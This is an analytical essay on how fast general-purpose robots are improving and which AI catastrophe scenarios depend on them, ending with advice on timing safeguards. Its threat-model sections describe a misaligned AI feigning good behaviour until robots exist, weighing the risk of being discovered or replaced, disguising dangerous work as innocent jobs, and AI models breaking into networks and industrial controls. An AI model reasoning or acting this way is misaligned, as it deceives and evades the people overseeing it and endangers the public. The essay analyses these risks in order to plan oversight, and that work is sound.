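A robot that corrects nine in ten of its errors finishes more jobs than one that makes a fifth as many errors but can't correct any. If it succeeds on 95% of attempts, it needs only about 5% more attempts, so it loses little time. Gobano says the ability to correct errors is central to its towel robot. DeGeurin quotes a LinkedIn post in which the company's founder described the robots as trying, sometimes failing and eventually succeeding.

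The robot first has to notice the error. In one recent test, a robot nearly closed a laptop in all 25 trials but fully closed it in only 17. A robot that checked the lid could have pushed again. The error must also be reversible, and Epoch AI points out that cooking often doesn't allow a second attempt because the timing matters. If one of the 20 steps is irreversible and succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job can succeed at most 95% of the time. This helps explain why robots are so much further along with laundry than with cooking, since they can shake out a badly folded shirt and fold it again.

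Real errors aren't independent either. A robot might average 95% per step because it works perfectly in 19 homes out of 20 and fails at everything in the last one, where the dishwasher has an unusual latch. It would finish 95% of jobs, not the 36% expected if errors were independent. A robot that makes occasional mistakes everywhere could have the same average per step, but the first robot is much closer to being a product. Companies could show which kind they have by publishing results for whole jobs, home by home.

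### What viewers can't see in a video

Disagreement about robots often starts with a video that everyone has watched. If a robot succeeds on 10% of its attempts and its makers film 20 of them, the chance of at least one good take is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

A perfect clip is therefore weak evidence of reliability unless viewers know how many attempts it took. Figure's package-sorting video was more informative because it ran for an hour without cuts. Editing can also hide a robot's speed. Epoch AI found bedroom-tidying clips that ran at up to ten times real speed, and one Skild AI video changed playback speed, which made it hard to tell how slow the robot was.

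A video can also hide the fact that a person is controlling the robot. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks complained that humanoid companies released videos of robots handling objects autonomously, but used teleoperation whenever they demonstrated this in person. In *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, Black (2026) writes that the machines in the famous backflip and dance videos usually have a human operator or follow a fixed program. If a company doesn't say whether its robot is acting alone, viewers can reasonably assume either, and those who assume it is will forecast earlier dates.

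Small differences in setup matter too. Google DeepMind's shoelace-tying robot succeeded 70% of the time on an "easy" version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, but 40% of the time on a "messy" version after 3,000. A researcher told BusinessGhana that in one of Physical Intelligence's air-fryer experiments, the robot's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after the team spent half an hour rewording the instructions. An optimist can take this as proof that the robot already had the skill. A sceptic would conclude that ordinary customers, who won't spend half an hour on the wording, would get the 5% success rate.

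### Independent tests

A shared test would remove much of this ambiguity, but robot tests are expensive. Someone has to buy the machines, repair them and put every object back after each attempt. Chatbot developers can compare their models on public leaderboards with very little of that work.

*RoboArena* (2025) spread robot testing across seven academic institutions. Evaluators ran two robot models one after the other on the same task, without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. The system relied on volunteers, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that teams that signed up to assess models often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. The organisers now flag models that have had few trials. Nvidia's RoboLab-120 avoids this problem because Nvidia staff run every test, but the tests are all simulated, and an Nvidia model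 took first place.

Two larger tests came out in 2026. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ten robot models on 18 real-world tasks, such as packing a backpack, inserting a charger and hanging up mugs. A non-profit foundation runs its leaderboard without commercial sponsorship. In July, the best model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded 12.8% of the time. Expert operators steering the same robots succeeded every time, which supports Russ Tedrake's view that robots fail because of their software rather than their hardware, at least for these tasks.

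Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested robots further from the laboratory in *RoboColosseum*. In September and October they ran 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, where paid evaluators made up tasks from whatever was at hand. They tested five robot models and three general-purpose AI models, none of which had been trained on the tasks. No model exceeded 13% success in any category of task. When tasks were grouped by the evaluators' difficulty ratings instead, success was 30.7% on the easiest and 0.4% on the hardest.

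The researchers also tested the five robot models after training them on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded on the same robot in the same place.

| Test | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| RoboDojo, 42 simulated tasks | 8.8% (people steering: 76%) |
| RoboDojo, 18 real tasks | 12.8% (people steering: 100%) |
| RoboColosseum, no task training, best result in any category | 13% |
| RoboColosseum, trained, low-cost single arm | 82.4% |
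| RoboColosseum, trained, research-grade arm | 84% |
| RoboColosseum, trained, two-armed robot | 93.6% |
| RoboColosseum, trained, humanoid | 0% |

π0.5 holds both the 12.8% and the 93.6%. RoboDojo's tasks are harder, and some of RoboColosseum's involve only one or two movements, such as closing a microwave door. Someone who wants to argue that robots are nearly ready, or nowhere near, can choose the number to match without saying anything false about the model. Success after training also varied widely from task to task. One model opened a drawer in all 25 trials and never managed to put a marker in a holder, while another never opened the drawer and succeeded with the marker 88% of the time.

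These results support the sceptics' view that robots cannot yet walk into a new place and be useful. They are less helpful for judging the speed of progress, because both tests are new and have no earlier scores to compare. There are hints of fast improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are not specialised robot models, got further through their tasks than the robot models they were compared with, by 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points on average. Anthropic's later figure of 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo would be a huge jump if it covers the full set of tasks. RoboDojo also awards partial credit, but the best robot model still averaged only 22.9 out of 100 on the real tasks in July.

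The humanoid result is a particular problem for forecasts of home robots. No model completed any of the humanoid's five tasks, even after 100 demonstrations of each, and on average the models met only 13% to 23% of the requirements. The humanoid had to move around as well as handle objects, so there were more ways to fail.

### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Brooks thinks humanoids will follow the same path as self-driving cars. Most of the early companies will disappear, and the survivors will redefine the goal as something easier. "Self-driving car" originally meant a private car that could take its owner anywhere, but now it usually means a taxi that works in certain cities. Cruise, the first company to offer a regular driverless service in a major US city centre, suspended operations in 2023, and General Motors closed it in December 2024.

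The wait between a demonstration and a paid service depends on which demonstration is counted. Waymo opened a paid driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, 33 years after the drive near Munich, 13 years after the race in a mock city, and 8 years after Brooks rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. If the towel-folding robot of 2010 is the counterpart of the Munich car, a 33-year wait would put paid household robots in about 2043. An 8-year wait from April 2025, when π0.5 first cleaned homes it had never seen, would end in 2033. The precedent is therefore consistent with almost any forecast except that useful home robots are a year away.

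Growth after that first paid service was slow but may now be speeding up. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf 2026) gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in ten weeks. The cars operate in 15 US metropolitan areas (Herger 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In California alone, they completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, but nearly half the miles they drive carry no passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

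Waymo's cars still need human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for small fixes such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. A company that sells home robots with remote helpers would also need enough staff to handle requests. If each robot needs six minutes of help an hour, one helper can cover at most ten robots, and far fewer when a network fault or a bad software update means they all need help at once.

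There are good reasons to expect home robots to take longer than self-driving cars. Roads have lanes, signs and rules, and a company can map a city before it starts operating there. Homes differ in layout and clutter, and their owners keep moving things. Driving is also a navigation task in which the car should avoid hitting anything, whereas a home robot has to touch almost everything it works on.

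But a driverless taxi has to handle every part of a trip, at speed, among people it could kill, before it can carry its first passenger. A robot that only folds laundry is useful to its owner even if it works slowly, stops when it is unsure and leaves difficult items unfolded. Robot developers can also start with modern neural networks, which did not exist for most of the 33 years. These differences seem to justify expecting a shorter wait for laundry and tidying than for driverless cars. The precedent fits much better for cooking on a gas stove or lifting an elderly person out of bed, where a single failure could be a disaster.

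### What Agility disclosed when it went public

Private robot companies rarely publish what their machines earn. Agility Robotics had to when it joined the Nasdaq in November 2026, through a merger that brought in about $465 million before expenses (Rojas, 2026, *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*). Its humanoid, Digit, carries bins and totes in warehouses and factories. Early customers include Toyota and the parts maker Schaeffler (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*).

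Humanoids already work commercially, and Agility's Digit is often cited as proof, but the scale is tiny. Agility had revenue of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of almost $140 million, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). Customers of the next model, Digit 5, will pay $100,000 a year per robot. At that price, Agility's 2025 revenue would cover one year's fees for 18 robots.

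The orders are much larger. Black describes contracts worth $300 million for 1,000 robots over three years, though Radar Digital calls the orders conditional. Black also sees a mismatch between the annual fee and the previous model's materials cost of $125,000. That comparison is too harsh, because each robot brings in $300,000 over the three years, which covers the materials early in the second year. Whether it also covers assembly, repairs and support depends on how often the robots break down.

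Digit costs the customer $50 an hour if it works a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, and about $14 an hour if it works 7,000 hours. To break even against a worker who costs $25 an hour, it would have to work two full shifts at human speed. Reliability matters to the buyer as well, because a robot that needs a person nearby to rescue it saves much less than its hourly price suggests.

Agility has built a factory that could make 10,000 robots a year, ten times the number on order. EconoTimes' *Agility Robotics Starts Nasdaq Trading After $465 Million Raise* (2026) reports that customers will first get access to Digit 5 in 2027. The company now has to report every quarter, so outsiders will be able to see whether the conditional orders turn into paid work.

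## Which AI threats depend on robots

A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about. Some AI threat models require robots that can do almost any manual job, so the disagreement over when such robots will exist matters a great deal for them. Others require only a networked pump or a person with a laboratory, so they don't depend on advances in robotics.

### Five kinds of physical reach

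The table sorts threats by the minimum physical reach needed to carry them out. "Capable robots" means robots that can do most manual jobs about as well as people.

| Physical reach needed | Example | If capable robots come in 2030 | If they come in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Online fraud or propaganda | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| People who act for the AI or on its advice | A novice doing laboratory work | More likely, since robots could replace helpers who refuse | Depends on finding willing or unwitting people |
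| Machines already on networks | An attack on a water plant | Somewhat more likely, since each robot is another machine to hijack | About as likely as without robots |
| Special-purpose machines | Armed drones, automated laboratories | Slightly more likely, since robots could help build them | Still possible decades earlier |
| General-purpose robots | An economy that runs without people | Possible in the 2030s | Very unlikely before 2060, unless another technology does the same work |

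The table assumes AI's mental abilities are the same in both cases, which may be unrealistic. If advanced AI does much of the research on robots, capable robots in 2030 would mean very advanced AI had arrived earlier. A forecaster who expects early robots for this reason should therefore consider all five kinds of threat more likely, including online fraud, but mostly because of the AI rather than the robots.

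### Laboratory skill and biological misuse

One widely discussed threat is that someone could use AI to help make a dangerous pathogen. The disease would spread without robots, but somebody would first have to do delicate laboratory work, such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid and keeping cells alive and uncontaminated. People usually learn these skills by watching and practising.

AI systems already have much of the written knowledge of biology. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better on computer-based tasks than experts and novices with only the internet.

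Results at the laboratory bench were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the research organisation Active Site. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers use this virus to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught the participants the techniques. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

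Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without it. This is one trial, but it suggests that AI's exam results can be a poor guide to what people will do with its help in a laboratory.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also got further through the procedures. Of those with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner.

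Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. A video shows how an experienced person holds and moves things, which is hard to explain in text. AI systems that watched through a camera and corrected people's movements might therefore help much more than a chatbot. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture.

The results suggest that the need for practical skill was still a barrier for untrained people using mid-2025 AI. They are much weaker evidence about later models, and they don't cover trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and may need only the knowledge. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did each task separately, so someone starting from nothing would face more obstacles.

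Automated laboratories could weaken the protection without any general-purpose robot. Their machines measure and move liquids in a space built around the equipment. Hong and colleagues point out that they didn't test AI combined with such tools. General-purpose robots are much further from doing this work. If a robot succeeded at each of 20 steps 65% of the time, GR00T 2's success rate on its filter-paper task, and couldn't repair its mistakes, it would complete the whole procedure about once in 5,500 attempts.

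If machines do the laboratory work, protecting the public depends on controlling who can use them. A company that runs experiments for remote customers can check who they are and what they order. Capable robots in 2030 could weaken that check too, because a buyer could have one do skilled laboratory work at home without going through a company. If such robots don't arrive until 2060, practical skill will remain an obstacle for longer in ordinary laboratories, but highly automated ones could still make skill less important long before then.

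### Physical harm from a hacked network

Pumps, valves, motors and circuit breakers already do a lot of physical work, and computers control many of them. An attacker who takes over those computers can cause physical harm without building anything.

The clearest recent evidence that AI is good at breaking into networks comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no easy way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In April, by contrast, the institute had reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network (AI Security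 Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that the target was an ordinary business network, so the test did not directly measure whether the models could damage a power station.

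In a test at the consulting firm Booz Allen's isolated industrial laboratory, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. But damaging equipment is harder than moving it, because real plants have relief valves, mechanical stops and operators who notice when something is wrong.

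Industrial equipment in real plants is also often not fully isolated from other networks. The security firm Forescout found that only 13% of the network segments containing such equipment were fully isolated (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). The other 87% aren't necessarily open to the internet, since many may just contain office computers as well. But the Zero Energy results suggest that AI could get into an office network, which would bring it closer to reaching the machines.

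Safeguards on commercial models help, but anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that these public models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at hacking. A later comparison found a smaller gap, but it came before the biggest recent advances, so the gap may have widened again. Either way, the hacking threat is developing over months, while forecasters disagree by decades about robots.

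Robots would change what cyberattacks can do and could affect how long the damage lasts. A hacker who controlled a fleet of home or factory robots could use them to grasp and carry things in thousands of buildings, which is impossible with a hacked pump. After an attack today, technicians can drive to the site, close a valve by hand and replace what broke. An AI system could physically stop them only if it had robots or people working for it.

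### Soldiers and workers who can refuse

A small group that wants to seize a country normally needs thousands of people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow its orders, or at least stay in their barracks, and civil servants and workers have to keep the country running afterwards. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove much of this need and so make coups possible even in established democracies.

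The report describes four ways to stage a coup with military robots and drones:

- A head of state orders machines that put the leader's commands above the law to seize power.
- A developer gives the machines a hidden loyalty that military tests fail to find.
- A group with much better hacking tools than anyone else takes control of them.
- A group secretly builds its own force.

The group doesn't need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. That makes early, partial automation more dangerous than its scale suggests. In the first three cases, though, the army must already have deployed autonomous weapons widely, so the timing depends on military purchases as well as technical progress.

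It also depends on which machines the group needs. Drones mostly need to navigate, which machines already do much better than they handle objects, so agreeing with Rodney Brooks that dexterity will take decades gives little reason to dismiss a coup that uses drones an army already owns. But a group building weapons in secret would have to make them without factory workers who could report it, and that would take robots able to run whole factories. In Forethought's example, the head of an AI company orders a workforce of general-purpose robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones, and thousands of them then patrol the capital.

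General-purpose robots would matter most after a coup. AI could replace many striking office workers without robots, but not the people who repair power lines, unload ships or nurse patients. Coup leaders could use drones to threaten those workers, but threats are a poor way to get skilled repairs done. Manual workers would keep the power to make a country ungovernable until 2060 if robots can't do their jobs before then, but could lose it within a few years of mass production if robots can do them in 2030.

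Forethought also describes coups in which no machine uses force. A president could use AI to win elections, watch opponents and remove the limits on presidential power. Officers could hack an AI adviser that the whole military relies on and have it tell every commander that the coup has already succeeded. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010 without any of this technology. A coup therefore does not require robots, but they could greatly reduce how many people have to agree to it and make it harder to undo.

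The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It explains well what could follow if such systems existed, but offers little evidence about when they will exist.

### Running power stations without people

The threat that depends most on robots is a takeover in which AI systems kill or disable humanity and then carry on without it. AI systems need electricity and working chips. If they removed people before robots could do the necessary work, power stations would eventually run short of fuel or break down, and computers would wear out with nobody to make new ones.

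In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) defines the term as a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Such a population would have to mine quartz, refine it into silicon, make chips from that, and repair everything involved. Cotra's median forecast for this milestone is ten years, while Timothy B. Lee's is 50. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

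In their debate, Cotra and Lee also discuss how many people AI systems would still need before then. Cotra's guess is that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. If the work of $W$ people keeps the AI systems running and machines take over a share $a$ of it, the number of people they still need is

$$N = W(1 - a)$$

Suppose $W$ is 30 million. Automating 99% of the work would leave 300,000 people, and automating 99.9% would leave 30,000. To leave only 1,000, machines would have to do 99.997% of it. The last percent matters a great deal here, although an ordinary business might never bother to automate it. Lee expects most jobs to go to specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of the work, with a person nearby to do the rest.

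Those people would also have to be in the right places. If a mine in Chile needs someone to fix a machine, a willing helper in Taiwan is no use. For this reason, Lee doubts that thousands of people could be enough, while Cotra finds it plausible if millions of robots do everything else. The number matters because a few thousand people might be willing to help, or the AI might be able to force them, but it is hard to imagine tens of millions working for years for a system that had attacked humanity.

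AI systems could reduce $W$ by using fewer computers, but probably not in proportion, because a chip factory needs most of its machines, chemicals and specialists whether it makes a thousand chips or a million. The systems could also run for a while on existing chips and solar panels, which need no fuel. That would give them more time to build what they lacked, but they would still need robots or people to build it.

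Cotra thinks AI could be a threat without robots, because systems much more capable than people might design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such a technology might take decades to develop, and compares the problem to building a mechanical bird that is as efficient as a real one and can land on a branch. If Cotra is right, slow progress on robot hands would be less reassuring than it looks.

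### "No robots, so no catastrophe"

People who expect robots to take decades sometimes conclude that an AI catastrophe is at least as far away. Their argument has three premises:

1. An AI catastrophe needs a lot of physical work, either to cause it or to keep the AI running afterwards.
2. Only robots could do that work for an AI system.
3. Capable robots are decades away.

An AI takeover without people's help would require a lot of physical work, but some other catastrophes would not. A pathogen copies itself, so creating one takes little work compared with the harm it could do. A cyberattack also takes little physical work. It would be hard to kill a tenth of humanity with one, but a cyberattack that caused a long blackout across a large country could kill many people.

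People who doubt that an AI would need robots usually argue that humans could do the physical work for it. An AI with money could hire them, and a persuasive enough one could deceive or recruit them. Companies already use people this way for harmless purposes, as when Waymo pays gig workers to shut a car door. Lee accepts that AI could one day run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doubts that people would put up with it.

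People are less useful for doing an AI's physical work when the AI has to keep its purpose secret. If each of $n$ helpers has an independent chance $q$ of reporting the plan, the chance that none of them does is $(1-q)^n$. With a 2% chance each, ten helpers would keep the secret 82% of the time, a hundred would keep it 13% of the time, and a thousand almost certainly wouldn't. The reply that an AI could use people instead of robots is therefore convincing for harms that need a few people, and weaker for those that need many knowing accomplices.

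An AI system could get round this by giving people jobs that look ordinary. A builder who puts up a warehouse rarely asks what the owner will do with it, and most helpers might never learn anything worth reporting. The approach depends on whether the dangerous parts of a plan can be split into jobs that look innocent. This seems easy when the plan is to build data centres or robot factories, which many honest companies also want, and much harder when it is to attack the people doing the work.

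The premise forecasters disagree on is that capable robots are decades away, and advanced AI might make it false. In an interview with Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says he expects superintelligent systems to be limited by their lack of physical reach, put their resources into robotics and create a robot economy in months. Estimates that assume human managers imply far slower growth in robot production. Even if the AI systems took several years, the date when capable robots arrived would depend more on AI progress than on the history of robotics.

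AI systems with harmful goals but no robots could behave well, help people build robots and act on those goals later. Slow progress in robotics would then delay a catastrophe without preventing it, and good behaviour in the meantime would be poor evidence that the systems were safe.

Waiting has costs for such a system, however. Researchers might discover its goals, or its developer might replace it. Let $s_0$ be its chance of success if it acts now, $s_1$ its chance once capable robots exist, and $h$ the chance each year that people discover or replace it. Waiting $T$ years gives the better chance of success if

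$$s_1(1-h)^T > s_0$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system has a 10% chance of success if it acts at once ($s_0$), a 60% chance if it survives until robots arrive and acts then ($s_1$), and a 5% chance each year of being discovered or replaced while it waits ($h$). If robots arrive in 2030, four years away, waiting gives the system about a 49% chance of success. If they arrive in 2060, waiting gives it a 10.5% chance, hardly better than acting at once. If $h$ is 10% instead, the 2060 figure falls below 2%.

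Late robots therefore make a successful takeover much less likely in this model. But they remove most of the reason to wait, so they could make a premature attempt more likely, and a failed attempt could still kill a great many people. The model understates how hard it would be for a harmful goal to last until 2060. Developers replace AI systems far more often than every 34 years, so the goal would have to survive through many generations of them.

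### The claim that robots add little

Some people instead conclude from the same replies that robots seem like a distraction, because AI could do enormous harm through pathogens, hacked networks and hired people, and could take over politically without using force.

Sudden harm from AI largely does not depend on robots. The arrival date of general-purpose robots has relatively little effect on the threat of biological misuse or cyberattack, and the best recent evidence of physical danger comes from software that breaks into existing machines. Anyone who waits for robots that can do household chores before worrying about these threats will start too late.

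The argument that human helpers could replace robots is much less convincing for lasting control. Human helpers can change their minds, talk to the police or stop work, so a group or an AI system that depends on millions of them has to keep them reasonably content. Robots could end that dependence. They could also let an AI system survive without humanity. Needing humans to survive may now be one of the strongest practical reasons for a system with harmful goals not to attack. If capable robots arrived early, they would remove that reason while methods for checking AI systems' goals were still immature.

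Political takeover is an intermediate case. A leader could seize power without robots and then hold it with software that does office work, surveillance and a loyal police force. But a regime that needs miners, nurses and electricians still has to bargain with them, as dictators do today. Robots would make such a regime more stable, but it could exist without them.

### Expert estimates of catastrophe

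Surveys of experts give probabilities of an AI catastrophe but little information about how it would happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports two sets of forecasts for an AI-caused event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. One comes from experts on the institute's LEAP panel, who answered a similar question in May and June 2026. The other is the median forecast of four leading AI models in September.

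| By the end of | LEAP experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

The AI models' forecasts for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. One AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test in July, but that test uses questions whose answers are known fairly soon, so it can't show whether a forecast of an unprecedented event in 2050 is reliable.

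The experts put more of the risk after 2050 (3 percentage points) than before it (2 points). They may have thought the worst outcomes depend on future robots, but the later period is also twice as long and AI will probably be more capable in it, so the dates alone can't show the experts' reasoning.

No survey seems to include a direct question about which AI threats depend on robots. The institute's categories include epidemics, cyber incidents and incidents in which AI acts against people's intentions, but none specifies the physical means. An incident in the last category could involve hired people, hacked machines or an army of robots.

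Robot forecasts are hard to connect with risk when a survey records only the probability of catastrophe and not its cause. Suppose two experts each give a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050, one thinking of an engineered disease and the other of AI systems that replace humanity with robots. The survey would show them agreeing. But if both learned that capable robots wouldn't arrive until 2060, the first expert would hardly change the estimate, while the second would cut it to almost nothing.

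The institute already uses a type of question that could help separate threats that depend on robots from those that don't. It asks AI models how their forecasts would change if AI progressed faster than they expect. When each model assumed a score on an index of AI ability that it had given a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, the combined forecast of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Researchers could ask experts for the chance of catastrophe by 2050 if capable robots arrive in 2030, and again if they arrive in 2060, with AI's mental abilities the same in both cases. Similar answers would mean that experts mostly fear harms that don't need robots. If the answers for 2030 were several times higher, much of the risk they see would depend on when capable robots arrive.

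## Planning oversight when the dates are uncertain

Anyone responsible for a safeguard against dangerous robots has to decide when to start building it, though forecasters disagree by decades about when such robots will exist. The median forecast is a poor guide because a safeguard that comes too late may be useless, which is worse than wasting some money by building it too early.

Suppose forecasters see a 10% chance that robots will be able to do dangerous, skilled laboratory work in a home garage by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2040. Suppose also that the safeguard is a licensing system for such robots, which takes four years to build. A planner who works from the median date would start in 2036 and have an even chance of finishing too late. To cut that chance to 10%, the planner would have to start nine years earlier, in 2027.

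### When an early start is worth its cost

Let $F(t)$ be the chance that the ability exists by year $t$, $h$ the harm the safeguard would prevent in each year the ability exists, and $c$ the yearly cost of running the safeguard. Having it in place in year $t$ is worthwhile if

$$F(t) \times h > c$$

If licensing costs $100 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of harm a year, the planner should want it ready once the chance reaches 10%, which means starting in 2027. If it would prevent only $200 million a year, the chance has to reach 50%, which means starting in 2036. If it would prevent less than $100 million a year, it is never worth having. If it would prevent $10 billion a year, a 1% chance is enough, and 2027 is probably too late to start.

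Sometimes it is better to wait and learn more, but a delay can also cost more than it saves. Suppose the system would prevent $2 billion of harm a year. By the same rule, it should be ready when the chance reaches 5%, some time before 2031, so work should start at once. Starting in 2029 instead would leave 2031 and 2032 unprotected. If the chances in those years are 10% and about 14%, the expected harm over the two years is about $490 million. The delay saves $200 million in running costs, so its net cost is about $290 million.

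But suppose the system also costs $1 billion to build, and there is a 40% chance that robots will change so much by 2029 that an early version would be worthless. Waiting then saves an expected $400 million in rebuilding, so it is the better choice. If the harm were $10 billion a year, waiting would cost more than $2 billion, so the planner should build now and accept the risk of rebuilding.

The value of waiting depends on why the forecasts are spread out. If the spread is mostly disagreement, one good experiment on delicate handling could move the 10% date by years. If it is mostly uncertainty, the planner may learn very little from waiting two more years, and it may be better to shorten the lead time. Drafting the licensing rules and test methods in advance is cheap. If it cut the remaining work from four years to two, the planner could put off the expensive part until 2029 and still be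 ready by 2031.

### Fixed dates, triggers and safeguards that work either way

A fixed date gives companies time to prepare, but it doesn't change when the technology advances. The European Union published its new Machinery Regulation in June 2023 and allowed 42 months before most of it applies, on 20 January 2027, according to *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* (Murphy, 2026). Google announced RT-2 a month after the regulation was published, so the EU settled the text before the current kind of robot model was public.

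Under a plan with triggers, work starts when tests show that an ability has reached a given level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a developed example, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It also sets "alert thresholds", intended to warn that a model may reach such a level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google can test more often or move the thresholds.

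Triggers only help if they give enough warning. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its forthcoming Astra model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. A safeguard that takes four years to build can't depend on such short notice. The response has to be ready too, and according to the 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the critical level.

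Companies can also change their triggers. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July, when the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. Some revisions are sensible as companies learn more, but a government that relies on a company's trigger needs to know who can change it.

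Other safeguards are useful whether capable robots arrive in 2030 or 2060. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) recommends measures against biological threats, including screening DNA orders, monitoring for outbreaks and preparing a response. Outbreak monitoring works equally well whether a person or a robot did the laboratory work. Planners should usually pay for such measures first, because the money isn't wasted if they are wrong about robots. They can reserve triggers for expensive measures that only make sense if robots arrive, and set a date to review the triggers in case they measure the wrong thing.

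### Four possible triggers

*The jagged frontier gets a body* (Candelon and Asséo, 2026) argues that physical AI will spread task by task. If so, no single measurement can represent physical ability as a whole. The evidence on robots suggests four measurements that planners could track together.

| Trigger | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success at unannounced chores in unseen homes | Robots can transfer skills to new places | Tidying needs little force or touch, so success may say little about laboratories or factories |
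| Hours of work without human help | Robots no longer need a person nearby | Companies can choose easy jobs, or leave remote help out of the count |
| Number of capable robots in use | Robots could matter to the economy, or to an attacker | Many humanoids are for show, and a software update could make a clumsy fleet capable overnight |
| Robots' share of the labour in making robots | Robot production is becoming independent of people | The figure may cover only final assembly, leaving out mines, gears and chips |

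Outsiders should run the home test. Figure's 56% in unfamiliar homes is a useful starting point, but it comes from the company's own trial.

It is easier than it looks to verify how long robots can work without help. If robots work $T$ hours in total without needing help, a tester can be about 95% confident that they need it less than once every $T/3$ hours on average. Showing that robots average 1,000 hours between interventions therefore takes about 3,000 hours without one, or 30 hours each for 100 robots. But a test that short would miss failures caused by wear, and the result would apply only to the jobs the robots did during the test.

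The right fleet size for a trigger depends on how fast the fleet is growing. If $D$ is the number of robots at which the danger begins, $L$ the lead time of the safeguard and $d$ the time the fleet takes to double, work has to start when the fleet reaches

$$\frac{D}{2^{L/d}}$$

Suppose the danger begins at 10 million robots and the safeguard takes four years to build. If the fleet doubles every two years, work on the safeguard should start at 2.5 million robots. If it doubles every year, the trigger falls to 625,000, and if it doubles every six months, to about 39,000. By one count, China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, which would already exceed the lowest trigger. But most of those machines can't do useful manual work, so a fleet count needs to be combined with a test of ability.

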